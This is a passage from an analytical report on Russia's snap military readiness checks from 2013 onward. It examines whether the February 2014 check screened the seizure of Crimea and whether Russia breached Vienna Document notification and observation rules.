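| 7–12 September 2015 | Central district | — | 6 | Partly |
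| 8–13 February 2016 | Southern district | 8,500 | 6 | Yes |
| 14–22 June 2016 | Units across the country | — | 9 | Partly |
| 25–31 August 2016 | Southern district, parts of Western and Central | — | 7 | Mostly inside |
| 20–25 August 2018 | Central and Eastern districts | — | 6 | Mostly outside |
| 17–21 July 2020 | Southern and Western districts | 150,000 | 5 | Yes |
| From 14 April 2023 | Pacific Fleet | 25,000 | — | No |
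| 19–20 May 2026 | Nuclear forces, with Belarusian units | 64,000 for the whole exercise | 2 | Partly |

Counts differ because sources use different minimum sizes. Anthony counts six checks in 2013, and The Moscow Times' *Armed Forces Conducting Combat Readiness Drills* (2014) counts at least six. OSW lists eight major ones by the end of May alone, but four of those tested only a single division or fleet. The table excludes those four and adds the checks of July and October, for a total of six, which are probably the same six that Anthony counts. It also omits a check in April 2014 that Anthony mentions without dates or size.

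OSW's totals for the first checks of 2013 are all below the notification threshold of 9,000 troops, so on troop numbers alone Russia did not need the alert exemption. But these totals cover only the live-firing phase, so more troops may have been involved, and the threshold is only 3,000 for a parachute assault or a landing from the sea. The exemption mattered more for the larger checks of 2014.

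Russia did give notice of some checks. When the nationwide check of June 2016 began, Deputy Defence Minister Anatoly Antonov said that Russia had notified other countries under the Vienna Document (The Moscow Times, 2016). Shoigu said the check was meant to test how quickly the army could mobilise special units and send them to the scene of a disaster.

Nearly all of the checks lasted more than three days. But individual units may have spent much less time in the field, because the General Staff can call out some units late and send others home early.

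### How far to trust the numbers

Anyone who studies these checks has to rely heavily on announcements from the Russian Defence Ministry. Johan Norberg of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has spent years reconstructing Russian exercises from them. Norberg and Simpson (2021), in *Zapad 2021 and Russia’s Potential for Warfighting*, describe this material as "often vague, sometimes inconsistent and always nearly impossible to verify" from independent open sources. They assume it reflects real exercises but warn that Russia may inflate its strength to intimidate others and probably omits many important parts.

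That is good enough for following a trend over ten years but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular force had 8,000 or 14,000 soldiers in the field, which the Vienna Document requires.

The July 2013 total of 160,000 soldiers is the clearest case of an implausible figure. The ministry first announced about 1,000 tanks and other armoured vehicles, which Golts pointed out was one for every 160 soldiers, far too few for a modern army. It then raised the number to 5,000. The Eastern district had little more than 1,000, so the other 4,000 would have had to arrive from central Russia within two or three days. Shoigu said the railways had used 700 carriages to move equipment east, enough for only 1,400 vehicles even at two per carriage.

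Golts also counted the units named in the ministry's own statements, found about a dozen brigades, and concluded that at most 40,000 troops had taken part. This rough estimate may be somewhat low, since 70 warships and 130 aircraft also need crews, but those crews could hardly account for the other 120,000 troops in the ministry's total. Golts suspected that the generals had added up every unit in two districts, including those that never left barracks. If so, the total reflects the size of the commands under inspection and is a poor measure of how many soldiers moved.

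Golts argues that the ministry understates the size of its exercises in European Russia, where a large exercise brings foreign observers, and exaggerates it in the Far East, where that is not a concern. NATO's figures for the strategic exercises partly fit this argument. Russia announced 11,920 troops for Zapad 2013, 12,500 for Kavkaz 2016 and 12,700 for Zapad 2017, all just short of the 13,000 that would have required observers. Outside estimates are 90,000, 120,000 and 60,000 to 70,000 respectively. Vostok 2014, in the Far East, fits less well, because the outside estimate of 155,000 is also higher than the 100,000 Russia announced.

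Snap checks don't follow the European half of the pattern either. In 2014 and again in 2020, the ministry announced about 150,000 troops for checks largely or wholly in European Russia, although in 2014 it maintained that only 38,000 of them counted under the Vienna Document. The alert exemption likely gave the ministry less reason to announce a small number. A large number also makes a stronger impression on neighbouring states.

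### Did the troops know?

There is decent evidence that some troops in 2013 had advance notice, which the exemption rules out. After the February check, the ministry announced that it was the first of a series. This gave commanders elsewhere a chance to inspect their equipment and prepare in case their turn came, and OSW thinks the ministry intended this. Russian media reported that the units in the Black Sea check had up to two weeks to prepare, and there were allegations that the surprise was fake.

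Golts notes that landing ships of the Baltic Fleet had stayed at Novorossiysk, a Black Sea port, after exercises in January, so they were available when the order came in March. They may also have been kept there for the check, but that would show only that the naval staff was planning ahead. The crews may not have known about it.

OSW still did not think the checks were a sham. Units now had weeks of warning at best, rather than months. In June 2013 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said the government would have to buy extra munitions that year, which suggests that the checks had used more than was budgeted. Two weeks is also much less than the 42 days' notice other states would normally receive.

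There is less direct evidence for later checks, but their timing provides some. In 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018, Russia held a large check in August or September, shortly before the strategic exercise and in a district that was about to host it. The July 2020 check also came in the run-up to Kavkaz 2020. Officers in the host district would very likely have expected an alert in the weeks before the exercise, though soldiers may still not have known the day or where they were going.

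Commanders also had strong reasons to seek advance warning from contacts on the General Staff, since their tanks might break down in front of the president. A later FOI study of exercises between 2009 and 2017, which the broadcaster Belsat summarised, found that since 2013 Russia had supervised readiness at the highest level of the state, with Putin taking part.

In 2015 Golts argued that a check which simulated a large war but ended without a strategic missile launch had probably not been planned beforehand, because Russia has to notify the United States before such a launch. He believed that the March 2015 check had been rushed, with so many late additions that the General Staff lost track of which units were where. But the agreement on missile launches requires only 24 hours' notice, so a launch shows only that somebody planned at least a day ahead, and the lack of one may just mean that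 the planners did not want to fire a missile.

Russia's ally Belarus has been unusually frank about how such checks work. In January 2026 its defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, announced a series of readiness inspections. According to TASS, he said they were part of a training schedule but would surprise the units concerned. The later Russian checks probably worked similarly, with headquarters planning them, commanders often able to guess roughly when they would come, and soldiers learning the date and destination when the alarm was raised.

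### During the war in Ukraine

Russia also described its buildup around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 as exercises and readiness checks. Snap checks have continued since the full-scale invasion, but the known large ones have tested forces that are mostly not committed to the war. *Russia's Pacific Fleet put on high alert for snap drills* (Associated Press, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Russia put its entire Pacific Fleet on high alert for a check with practice missile launches. No known check since 2022 has involved the land forces of whole military districts, as checks did in 2014 and 2020. With so much of its army at the front, Russia would have few brigades available for one.

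The latest large check took place on 19 and 20 May 2026 and tested the nuclear forces. Gerasimov described it as the first stage of a joint exercise with Belarus, in which troops went on alert and received nuclear munitions for use in combat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) concluded from the published footage that the warheads were most likely dummies. The ministry said the whole exercise involved more than 64,000 troops, over 200 missile launchers, 73 surface ships and 13 submarines. Russia launched nuclear-capable missiles on 21 May, after the surprise stage had ended, according to Reuters' *Russia holds major nuclear drills with 64,000 troops* (2026).

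Russia announced this check suddenly, two days after a Ukrainian drone attack on Moscow, and the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) treats the timing as nuclear signalling. That doesn't mean the staffs improvised the check in two days, since it required some coordination between the Russian and Belarusian armies. A Belarusian crew fired a missile from a range in southern Russia, and Russian convoys met Belarusian launchers in the field to hand over the mock warheads. Belarus also announced the check a day before Russia did, so Belarusian soldiers could have learned of it from the news before it started.

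## The February 2014 check and the seizure of Crimea

Russian troops had been moving towards Crimea for about four days when Putin ordered the snap check of 26 February 2014, so the check can't have hidden the start of the operation. It probably disguised some of the flights that followed, and it kept American intelligence analysts watching the wrong troops. It also gave Ukraine's leaders another reason not to fight, although they already had several.

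The crisis began in Kyiv, where months of protest drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power on 22 February. Russia lost a friendly government in the country that hosted its Black Sea Fleet, at Sevastopol in Crimea. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), puts the fleet's strength there at about 12,000, with only one infantry brigade. Ukraine had between 15,000 and 18,800 personnel on the peninsula, as well as 41 tanks and 160 infantry fighting vehicles, which the Russians lacked. Russia needed to bring more troops into Crimea, preferably before Ukraine decided to stop them.

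### Day by day

The events in Crimea below mostly follow the chronology of Kofman and colleagues. The entries on the check come mainly from Russian announcements.

| Date (2014) | The check | Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | | Russian and Ukrainian units go on alert as the protests in Kyiv turn violent |
| 22–23 February | | Yanukovych falls; special forces and airborne battalions leave their bases in Russia, some by air to the coast opposite Crimea |
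| 24 February | | Sevastopol's council installs a Russian citizen as mayor; Russian marines drive armoured carriers into the city square |
| 25 February | Defence Ministry invites the US military attaché to a briefing on a coming exercise | A landing ship brings about 200 special forces soldiers to Sevastopol |
| 26 February | Alert begins at 14:00 Moscow time in the Western and part of the Central district, with 150,000 troops announced | Transport planes carry troops to Anapa, just east of Crimea |
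| 27 February | Units continue to deploy | About 50 special forces soldiers seize the parliament building; troops surround Belbek air base that night |
| 28 February | Two brigades from the Central district are on an 800-kilometre march | Russian forces seize Simferopol airport and start flying in airborne troops; 11 helicopters cross from Russia |
| 1–2 March | Exercises continue | Landing ships bring reinforcements; Russian troops surround or take over bases and blockade the Ukrainian fleet |
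| 3 March | Putin watches the final phase and orders the troops home | Russian troops take another airfield |
| 4 March | Kremlin publishes the order | Putin denies that the soldiers in Crimea are Russian |
| 6 March | | Regular army units begin crossing by the Kerch ferry; Crimea's parliament sets a referendum for 16 March |
| 7 March | Deadline for all units to be back at base | The occupation continues; Russia annexes Crimea on 18 March |

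Reports give different end dates for the check because the troops needed several days to return home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Putin sending message to Ukraine with Russian military drills?* gave 7 March as the last day. Gutterman (2014), in *Putin puts troops in western Russia on alert in drill*, reported Shoigu's statement that the two stages would end on 3 March. Russia Beyond the Headlines' *Russian military drills “unrelated” to Ukraine events* (2014) reported that the drills would run until 3 March and the troops would be back by 7 March.

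The check ran from 26 February to 3 March. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Russian Troops Back to Bases After Exercises* (2014), Putin flew to the Leningrad region on Monday 3 March, watched the final phase and then ordered the troops home. Agence France-Presse's *Putin calls end to snap drill of armed forces* (2014) dates the order to Tuesday, when the Kremlin published it. NPR's *Putin Says Those Aren't Russian Forces In Crimea* reported that people generally took the order as a good sign, although the check had always been due to end on 3 March.

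### What it would mean for the check to screen the seizure

One military activity screens another if it makes the other harder to notice, understand or resist. The check could have done this in four ways:

- **Concealment:** it gave troop movements towards Crimea an innocent explanation.
- **Diversion:** it gave foreign analysts a bigger and louder event to study somewhere else.
- **Positioning:** it left units armed, loaded and close to Crimea when the order to go in came.
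- **Deterrence:** it threatened Ukraine with a much larger war if it fought for Crimea.

People often conflate the claim that the check concealed troop movements with the claim that it deterred Ukraine, but evidence for one may have no bearing on the other. For example, the check could have frightened Ukrainian ministers without hiding any aircraft. The two aims also conflict, because troops are easiest to hide in an exercise that looks routine, while a threat works only if the other side notices it and worries.

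### Which troops came from the check

Anthony makes the strongest claim about positioning and concealment. In his survey of 2014, he writes that Russia appears to have used the check to position forces that later took part in the operation, and as a "smokescreen" for moving special forces and airborne troops into Crimea. He relies on a chapter by the military analyst Anton Lavrov in *Brothers Armed* (2014), a collection edited by Colby Howard and Ruslan Pukhov. Kofman and colleagues reach much the same view, but they use the same book for parts of their chronology, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

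| Troops in Crimea | Arrival | Route | From the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810th Naval Infantry Brigade | Already there | | No |
| About 200 special forces soldiers | 25 February | Landing ship *Nikolai Filchenkov* | No, they arrived a day too early |
| About 300 soldiers | 27 February | A second landing ship | Unclear |
| Eight attack and three transport helicopters | 28 February | Flew in from Russia | Unclear |
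| Airborne troops, probably including the 31st brigade | From 28 February | By air from Ulyanovsk to Anapa, then across to Crimea | Probably |
| Reinforcements | 1–2 March | Landing ships | Unclear |
| Regular infantry, including the 18th brigade | March | Kerch ferry | Probably not |

Of the forces in the check, the airborne troops are the most likely to have gone on to Crimea. The check put the commands of the Airborne Troops and Military Transport Aviation on alert, The Moscow Times reported that day. According to Kofman and colleagues, about 40 Il-76 transport planes then left Ulyanovsk. The check's ostensible purpose was to move airborne troops and special forces north, but a large share of the planes took units south to Anapa. Defense Media Network lists paratroopers of the 31st brigade, which is based in Ulyanovsk, among the units reported in Crimea. The brigade's base and the planes'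 route suggest that its paratroopers were on board, but this is an inference.

These flights are also the ones the check could most plausibly have concealed, because other Il-76s were flying that week for ordinary reasons. Interfax's *CMD formations advance to designated areas as part of sudden checks* (2014) mentions ten flights carrying mobile command posts and special vehicles for the Central district's brigades. Anyone who saw a line of heavy transports on a runway could reasonably have assumed they were part of the check.

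The number of troops involved was small. An Il-76 holds a little over 100 paratroopers, so 40 planes could carry around 4,000 without vehicles, or less than 3 percent of the 150,000 the ministry announced. Most of the other troops seem to have done what the ministry said. The two brigades on the 800-kilometre march were heading to an unfamiliar training area, and part of the 76th Airborne Division was still near Leningrad on 3 March, when Putin called off its parachute jump because of bad weather. Gorenburg (2014), in *Crimea taught us a lesson, but not how the Russian military fights*, concluded that regular units took no part in the Crimean operation except as decoys on Ukraine's border. However, Kofman and colleagues report that regular brigades crossed by ferry from 6 March, so his conclusion holds only for the seizure itself.

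The first troops reached Crimea before the check began, so it can't explain how they got in. Kofman and colleagues date the first departures to 22 and 23 February, and Gorenburg also writes that Russia was transferring troops to Sevastopol before the Winter Olympics in Sochi closed on the 23rd. EMPR's *Crimea Occupation Chronicle* reports that the Black Sea Fleet's ships returned from Olympic duty on 25 February with several thousand soldiers. That figure is far higher than the 200 in the RAND chronology, and it may include troops who normally served at Sevastopol.

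The fleet's basing agreement with Ukraine, which allowed Russia to keep up to 25,000 troops in Crimea, gave these early arrivals better cover. Russian landing ships were an ordinary sight in Sevastopol. EMPR also counts two landing ships from the Baltic Fleet and two from the Northern Fleet among the nine that operated in the Black Sea during the occupation. The voyage from the Baltic takes roughly two weeks, so any Baltic ship that helped in the first days of March must have left well before the check.

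Business Standard reported that the troops sent to Crimea left from ports and airfields in the Southern Military District, which was outside the check. According to the RAND study, they left from Ulyanovsk, in the Central district, which was inside it. Both accounts could be right, since the troops could have started at Ulyanovsk and made their last stop before Crimea at Anapa, in the Southern district.

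### What foreign observers were watching

Norberg (2014), in *The Use of Russia's Military in the Crimean Crisis*, argued while the operation was still under way that the check was a diversion, with activity in the north drawing attention away from troops moving into the south. The check reportedly involved three armies and stretched from the Arctic to the Ukrainian border. Russian officials advertised its size but gave little detail about how many of the 150,000 troops actually left for the field. Meanwhile, the Southern district, which was closest to Crimea and had the highest readiness in the Russian forces, appeared to be going about "business as usual".

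The quiet in the Southern district has an innocent explanation. The district was already at high readiness because it was hosting the Olympics, so the General Staff would have learned little from a surprise test there. The quiet was still useful to Russia because the district's ports and airfields were the route into Crimea.

American officials later described being surprised in much the way Norberg suggests. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Scurries to Shore Up Spying on Russia* (2014), they were focused on the troops in Russia while forces already inside Crimea led the takeover. Many analysts had assumed that if Putin moved on Crimea, he would use the troops in the exercise. They had also underestimated the quality of the Russian forces on the peninsula.

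American analysts had seen signs of Putin's interest in Crimea since December, and the embassy in Kyiv sent a team there in early February. The team heard about new political groups hostile to Kyiv but found nothing that pointed to an invasion. Three days before the operation, intelligence chiefs told President Barack Obama that Russia could take the peninsula so quickly that Washington might learn of it only afterwards. On 26 February James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named Crimea as a flashpoint and said the Russian military was probably preparing for possible operations there.

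The next day, Clapper's office told members of Congress that the Russian buildup on Ukraine's border was a bluff, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Probes Why Spies Got Putin's Invasion Wrong* (2014). Part of the reasoning, according to The Daily Beast's *Putin’s Bluff?* (2014), was that intercepted communications contained no invasion plan and too few medical units had gone with the troops for a war. A senior intelligence official found the timing suspicious but had no reason to think the activity was more than an exercise.

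The two assessments can be reconciled. The analysts who counted medical units were right about the troops near the border, which did not invade that week. But the check had encouraged people to ask whether a very large army would cross the border, while Russia was taking Crimea with a few hundred special forces soldiers and a brigade of marines already stationed there. The analysts' mistake was to focus on the border, and this is the best evidence that the check was a diversion.

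Expectations outside the agencies varied. Fiona Hill of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told The Daily Beast that she did not expect a land invasion, but said Crimea was the one place where Russia might act, if somebody threatened its bases. Secretary of State John Kerry said on 27 February that the Russian foreign minister had assured him Russia respected Ukraine's territorial integrity. Kofman and colleagues think Western officials misread Russia's denials as a sign that it wanted a political settlement, and so urged caution when Ukraine was already losing the peninsula.

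The check also made observers more suspicious. After the ministry briefed the American attaché, analysts began to put "exercises" in quotation marks, and the US military's European Command asked for more satellites and other means of collecting intelligence. They remembered that Russia had used an exercise as cover before its 2008 war with Georgia. Russia is unlikely to have announced 150,000 troops next to Ukraine mainly to divert attention from the country.

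Much of the surprise had causes that would have existed without the check. The Russian soldiers in Crimea revealed nothing over their radios and telephones. The United States had no drones overhead and no officials on the peninsula, and it couldn't easily divert satellites from Afghanistan, Iran and North Korea. One official said the agencies had definitive information by the night of 27 February that Russia was using its military to take control. The next day, Clapper's office still would not express "high confidence" in such reports because it lacked corroboration.

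Officials later disagreed about whether they had been surprised. Senator John McCain called it a massive intelligence failure, while Clapper told WTOP, in *DNI Clapper*, that his agencies had given "anticipatory warning". Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, said in NPR's *U.S. knew of 'imminent' move in Crimea, top official says* (2014) that its assessment had gone from moderate to imminent. All three were defending or attacking a record, so their accounts deserve some caution. Briefings from the time suggest that the agencies foresaw where and how quickly Russia would move, but not which troops it would use.

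### Why Ukraine held back

On the day the check began, Sergei Strokan of the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* told The Christian Science Monitor that it was a clear message that Russia might respond as it had in Georgia if Ukraine used its army to restore control of Crimea. Norberg also read the check as a warning to others not to intervene.

The declassified record of the National Security and Defence Council's meeting on 28 February is good evidence that Ukraine's leaders had this fear. As Kofman and colleagues summarise it, almost none of the ministers and party leaders present would commit to a military response in Crimea. They worried that Russia would use any fighting to justify an invasion.

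According to the same record, Ukraine's leaders had other reasons to hold back. The defence minister thought only 1,500 to 2,000 of the troops in Crimea would obey an order to fight Russians. The head of the security service described the armed forces as demoralised and unreceptive to the new government, and the leadership suspected that the navy might defect. With so few reliable soldiers on the peninsula, the government might well have done nothing even if all Russian troops outside Crimea had stayed in barracks.

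When the Russian helicopters crossed into Crimea on 28 February, Ukraine sent up fighters and no more helicopter units followed, which suggests that resistance could still have made a difference. But most Ukrainian commanders in Crimea had no orders to resist, and within about a week Kyiv had lost effective control of its units there.

The threat also continued after the check ended. On 6 March Russia announced an air defence drill with a reported 3,500 troops from the Western district, and airborne and ground troops began exercises the next week. By April Russia had more than 40,000 troops near the border. Kofman and colleagues treat this force as part of the same exercise, but the order to return to base and the new drills suggest a series of separate activities. The later ones probably did more than the February check to discourage a counterattack, because they took place while Russian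 troops were besieging the Ukrainian bases.

### Russia's account

Shoigu denied on the first day that the check was related to the unrest in Ukraine. His deputy Anatoly Antonov told reporters that the ministry had planned it long before and that he saw no need to change the timing. He added that an exercise near the Finnish border would hardly have made anyone suspicious.

Putin repeated the denial on 4 March. In the Kremlin's *Vladimir Putin answered journalists' questions on the situation in Ukraine* (2014), he said that the check "had nothing to do with the events in Ukraine" and that he'd had the order ready. He also said there that the armed men in Crimea were local self-defence units, that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop, and that Russia was not considering taking Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula two weeks later. In the 2015 documentary *Crimea: The Way Home*, he confirmed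 that he had sent in military intelligence troops, and UNIAN's *Putin admits to personally orchestrating military seizure of Crimea* reports that he said he had directed the operation himself. Because at least two of his answers on 4 March were untrue, his denial about the check is weak evidence unless other sources support it.

In the same film, Putin dated the decision to the morning of 23 February. He said he had spent the night with his security chiefs arranging Yanukovych's rescue, and told them as they parted that they must begin work on returning Crimea to Russia. His account fits the troop departures of 22 and 23 February fairly well. But Euromaidan Press points out that Russia's campaign medal gives the operation's start date as 20 February, two days before Yanukovych fell. That date may only commemorate the day the units went on alert, or preparations may have been further along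 than Putin admitted.

Other evidence suggests that few people knew in advance. Myers (2014), in *Russia's Move Into Ukraine Said to Be Born in Shadows*, reports that Yanukovych's fall surprised the Russian elite. A couple of days before the troops appeared, Valentina Matviyenko, a member of Putin's security council, came out of its crisis meeting and declared an invasion of Crimea impossible, though she may have been lying.

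Norberg thought Russia had planned the operation well in advance. Kofman and colleagues agreed that the covert part followed a plan but doubted that the annexation did, because the politics looked improvised. Crimea's parliament first called a referendum for 25 May, then moved it to 30 March and finally to 16 March. Russia probably had a military plan ready, decided to use it around 22 or 23 February, and settled on annexation only when nobody resisted.

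By that reckoning, Putin ordered the check about three days after he decided to act in Crimea. The General Staff may still have planned it earlier, as Antonov said. It had held six large checks the year before, one of them also in February, and three days is a short time to organise an exercise for three armies. If the staff did plan the check earlier, it probably did not design it as a screen for the seizure. But Putin gave the final order knowing special forces were already on their way, and he could have postponed the check to avoid suspicion. It is hard to believe he did not see how it might help the seizure.

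### Whether 42 days' notice would have changed anything

Without the alert exemption, Russia would have had to give its neighbours written notice of the check by 15 January, more than five weeks before Yanukovych lost power. If the General Staff had already planned the exercise by then, Russia could have sent the notice and held the exercise on schedule. Its neighbours would probably have found an announced exercise less suspicious, and American analysts might have too.

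A planned exercise could have hidden the seizure at least as well as the check did, because it would also have given transport planes a reason to fly. Advance notice of an exercise in the Western and Central districts might have helped a very attentive analyst notice that flights to Anapa did not fit it, but the notice would not have had to give each plane's destination.

If the staff put the check together only after Yanukovych fell, notice sent on 23 February would have allowed it to start on 6 April at the earliest, nearly three weeks after the annexation. Russia would have had to give up the check or openly break the rules by holding it sooner.

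Russia could probably have seized Crimea without the check. By 28 February it had effectively confined the Ukrainian forces there using one incomplete naval infantry brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers, none of whom clearly came from the check. Groups of that size are also far below the notification threshold. The airborne reinforcements could have flown in without an exercise as cover, though at a greater risk of discovery.

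If Russia had gone ahead without notice, other governments could have cited a clear breach from 14:00 on 26 February, a day before the Crimean parliament building was seized. But the breach would have concerned three armies in western Russia, not the forces seizing Crimea. Foreign ministries would have demanded explanations about those armies, which might even have made the diversion more effective. An inspection would also have covered the wrong troops. If a neighbour had requested one as soon as the alert began, Russia could have kept the inspectors out until early on 28 February and then shown them tanks in the Western district.

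Stopping the seizure would have required reliable troops and a government willing to use them, and prior notice of the exercise would have provided neither. Some American officials told The Wall Street Journal that they could not have done much differently, and the Obama administration thought it would have had few options even with a clearer view of Putin's plans. Ukraine's interim leaders understood by 28 February that Russian forces were in Crimea and still chose restraint.

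Earlier exposure of the operation is somewhat more plausible, but a 42-day rule would have produced it only if Russia had obeyed the rule and cancelled the check. Without the check, 40 heavy transports leaving Ulyanovsk for the Black Sea coast would have been much harder to explain, and analysts might have connected them with Crimea on 26 February instead of the following night. This might have weakened Russia's denials and made Western governments less hopeful of a quick settlement.

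Russia's breach of a more specific rule in Crimea makes it doubtful that it would have obeyed a requirement to give prior notice of snap exercises. The agreement on the Black Sea Fleet, as Gorenburg notes, required Russia to notify Ukraine of significant troop movements in Crimea. Russia gave no advance notice of the landing ship that brought 300 soldiers on 27 February, though the ship went through the proper border procedures, and helicopters crossed the border the next day without permission. The duty to notify applied to the troops who were taking the peninsula, and Ukraine's government found that it had almost no means of keeping them out.

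## Whether the checks broke the rules

Russia probably broke the 72-hour rule in February 2014, when it kept a large force in the field for about five days, apparently without inviting observers. It did send the notice that the alert exemption requires. Whether it broke the rules again in March 2015 depends on whether drills in several military districts count as one activity or many. Norway, the neighbour with most reason to complain, decided there had been no breach.

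### Breach, misuse and gap

Critics of the snap checks have made three accusations, often without separating them, and each needs different evidence.

Anyone who alleges a breach has to name a written rule that applied, then show how many troops were in the field at the peak, how long they stayed and who commanded them. The best evidence would be Russia's notice, compared with inspectors' reports and satellite images.

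Misuse means keeping to the text while defeating its purpose. For example, Russia could end a large alert after 71 hours so that no foreign observer sees it. One such case is weak evidence of misuse, since a readiness test may need only three days. A long run of them would be stronger evidence, and planning papers on how to keep observers away would prove it.

A gap means that the text required nothing, and an exercise's location or troop count is usually enough to establish this. The July 2013 check, for example, took place mostly in the Far East, outside the area the text covers, so Russia had no obligations to its neighbours for most of it, however alarming 160,000 troops may have sounded.

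Russia can comply with one duty, breach another and not be subject to a third during a single check, because each duty has its own conditions. For example, it could give notice correctly, fail to invite observers, and have no duty to count the sailors on its warships.

### What Russia declared in February 2014

Deputy Defence Minister Anatoly Antonov briefed foreign military attachés on 26 February, the day the alert began. *Surprise drills of Russian army not related to situation in Ukraine* (Equipo Nizkor, 2014) reproduces a report of his remarks by the Russian agency ITAR-TASS. Antonov said Russia strictly complied with the Vienna Document and would therefore engage "no more than 38,000 personnel for no more than 72 hours". He warned the attachés not to confuse this number with the 150,000 he had also mentioned. The 38,000 were the troops covered by the document, namely the army, the airborne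 troops and the marines.

Russia notified the OSCE the same day. Daniel Baer, the US ambassador to the organisation, told its Permanent Council on 27 February that the United States had received the notification (*Statement on Russian Military Exercise*, 2014). So Russia met the notice requirement if the troops really had no warning.

Antonov also told the attachés that Russia had no obligation to inform its partners and was doing so out of openness. He was wrong about the obligation, because the 38,000 troops he reported were more than four times the notification threshold. He may have meant only that Russia did not have to give *advance* notice.

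It is less certain that the notice was complete. Antonov said that it listed the units, training ranges and tasks at each stage. Baer had received it but still asked about the expected course and duration of the exercise, the number and types of troops and equipment, and any plans to invite observers. The standard form should have answered most of these questions, so either the Russian notice lacked detail or the Americans did not believe it.

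### Which troops count

Part of the difference between 150,000 and 38,000 is legitimate. The rule, as Anthony summarises it, covers exercises by land forces, alone or combined with air and naval components. On that wording, Russia could reasonably leave out the crews of its 80 ships and its long-range bombers. It could also leave out any brigade that went on alert but stayed in barracks, because the thresholds apply only to troops in the field.

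In his ECFR essay, Golts explains the difference by interpreting Antonov as meaning that most of the 150,000 were east of the Urals, outside the zone of application. This fits badly with the forces The Moscow Times listed as on alert: the Western district, which lies entirely west of the Urals, and the Central district's Second Guards Army, headquartered at Samara on the Volga.

Antonov's own explanation, by branch of service, is more plausible, but it leaves 112,000 people to account for. The ministry announced 80 ships, 90 aircraft and a little over 110 helicopters, which need far fewer people. Most of the remainder were probably soldiers who never left barracks, if they took part at all. The ministry's total was also uncertain. The ITAR-TASS report also gives it as 110,000, and Baer noted that he had heard both numbers.

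Antonov's two figures sit just inside limits in the Vienna Document, and so do two others that Russia gave for snap checks:

| Figure Russia gave | Limit in the Vienna Document | What applies beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 38,000 troops (February 2014) | 40,000 troops | At most one such activity in three calendar years, and none without a forecast |
| Up to 880 tanks (February 2014) | 900 tanks | The same |
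| 72 hours (February 2014) | 72 hours | Invitation to observers |
| 8,500 troops (February 2016) | 9,000 troops | Notice to all participating states |

The last figure comes from TASS's *Russian snap check to involve 8,500 troops, 900 hardware units, 50 ships*, which also cites the ministry as saying the check was too small to require notification.

Russian officials seem to have chosen these numbers with the limits in view. This is an inference, though a fairly safe one for the 72 hours, since Antonov himself gave compliance as the reason for it. One figure 5 percent below a limit could be chance, but three in a single announcement are harder to explain that way. The Kaliningrad check of December 2014 is a counterexample, because the ministry announced 9,000 troops, exactly the number that requires notice, and an official trying to stay under the threshold would have announced fewer.

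The 40,000 limit belongs to the constraining provisions, and states have never agreed on whether those apply to alerts. An official who was sure that they did not would have had no reason to stay below 40,000. If the 38,000 was deliberate, Russia may have thought the limit applied, or just wanted to avoid the argument.

Keeping an exercise within the Vienna Document's limits is not an offence. A general staff that cuts its plan from 45,000 troops to 38,000 because of those limits has done what the drafters hoped. Russia broke the rules on size only if it fielded more troops than it declared.

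### Whether the check ended within 72 hours

The alert began at 14:00 Moscow time on 26 February, so 72 hours ran out at 14:00 on 1 March. The exercise was still going on then, and Putin watched its final phase on 3 March, about 120 hours after the alert began.

The check comes to 72 hours only if the count excludes the journey to the training grounds. The plan gave units two days to get there, and the combat exercise began on 28 February. Golts gives the three days as 28 February to 3 March, which is exactly 72 hours if the exercise started on the morning of the first date and finished on the morning of the second.

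The march should count, because a brigade driving 800 kilometres with its vehicles and weapons is in the field by any ordinary meaning of the phrase. Russia also sent its notice on the day of the alarm, treating the alarm as the start of the activity, so it can hardly claim under another paragraph that the activity started with the first live firing.

Even with the earlier start, Russia had to invite observers only if enough troops or equipment remained in the field after 1 March. If all 880 tanks had deployed, Russia would have had to withdraw about two-thirds of them within three days to get below the observation threshold. Nothing suggests that it did, and the announced schedule had the exercise at its height that weekend. Proving the breach, though, would require a count of the force on 1 or 2 March, and the ministry's totals for its exercises are too unreliable to use instead.

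Russia could also have argued that the check was several activities, because the units came from three armies and the airborne troops, each with its own commander. But the ministry had announced one inspection with one timetable and had given a single figure of 38,000 for the troops that counted, so dividing them up afterwards would have been awkward.

### The troops that stayed near Ukraine

Golts says Russia avoided having to invite observers by declaring the inspection over while leaving troops near the Ukrainian border. Each unit was now officially on a separate exercise, which involved advancing more than 500 kilometres to an unfamiliar training ground. Because the exercises were not joint, each stayed below the thresholds.

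Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* cites an estimate of 40,000 troops near Ukraine's eastern border and says that Russia had given no advance notice of the buildup. Russia replied that it was not required to give notice. The United States rejected this in a statement of 7 April, printed in Scoop's *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, saying that the number of troops and major weapons that counted under the Vienna Document exceeded its reporting levels.

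The two governments disagreed over the phrase "single operational command". Russia had a reasonable case if the only question was whether the units were on the same exercise, because brigades that train separately under their own commanders are separate activities, each too small to require notice. An outsider would have needed the orders or intercepted radio traffic to show that one headquarters was directing them all.

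Having separate training plans is a much weaker defence under the rule on concentrations of troops, which applies whatever a state calls the gathering. Forty thousand soldiers training along the same frontier in the same month look like a concentration. If the troops had no advance warning of the move, Russia could have used the alert exemption, but it would still have had to give notice on the day.

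In its 2015 compliance report, the US State Department wrote that the forces near Ukraine had exceeded the levels intended to trigger notification, but concluded only that Russia may have violated the requirement. The Daily Signal complained that the report criticised Russia's "selective implementation" of the Vienna Document without deciding whether Russia had complied with it. The caution is understandable, because the Americans could not easily show who commanded the tanks they could count from above.

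### Requests and inspections in 2014

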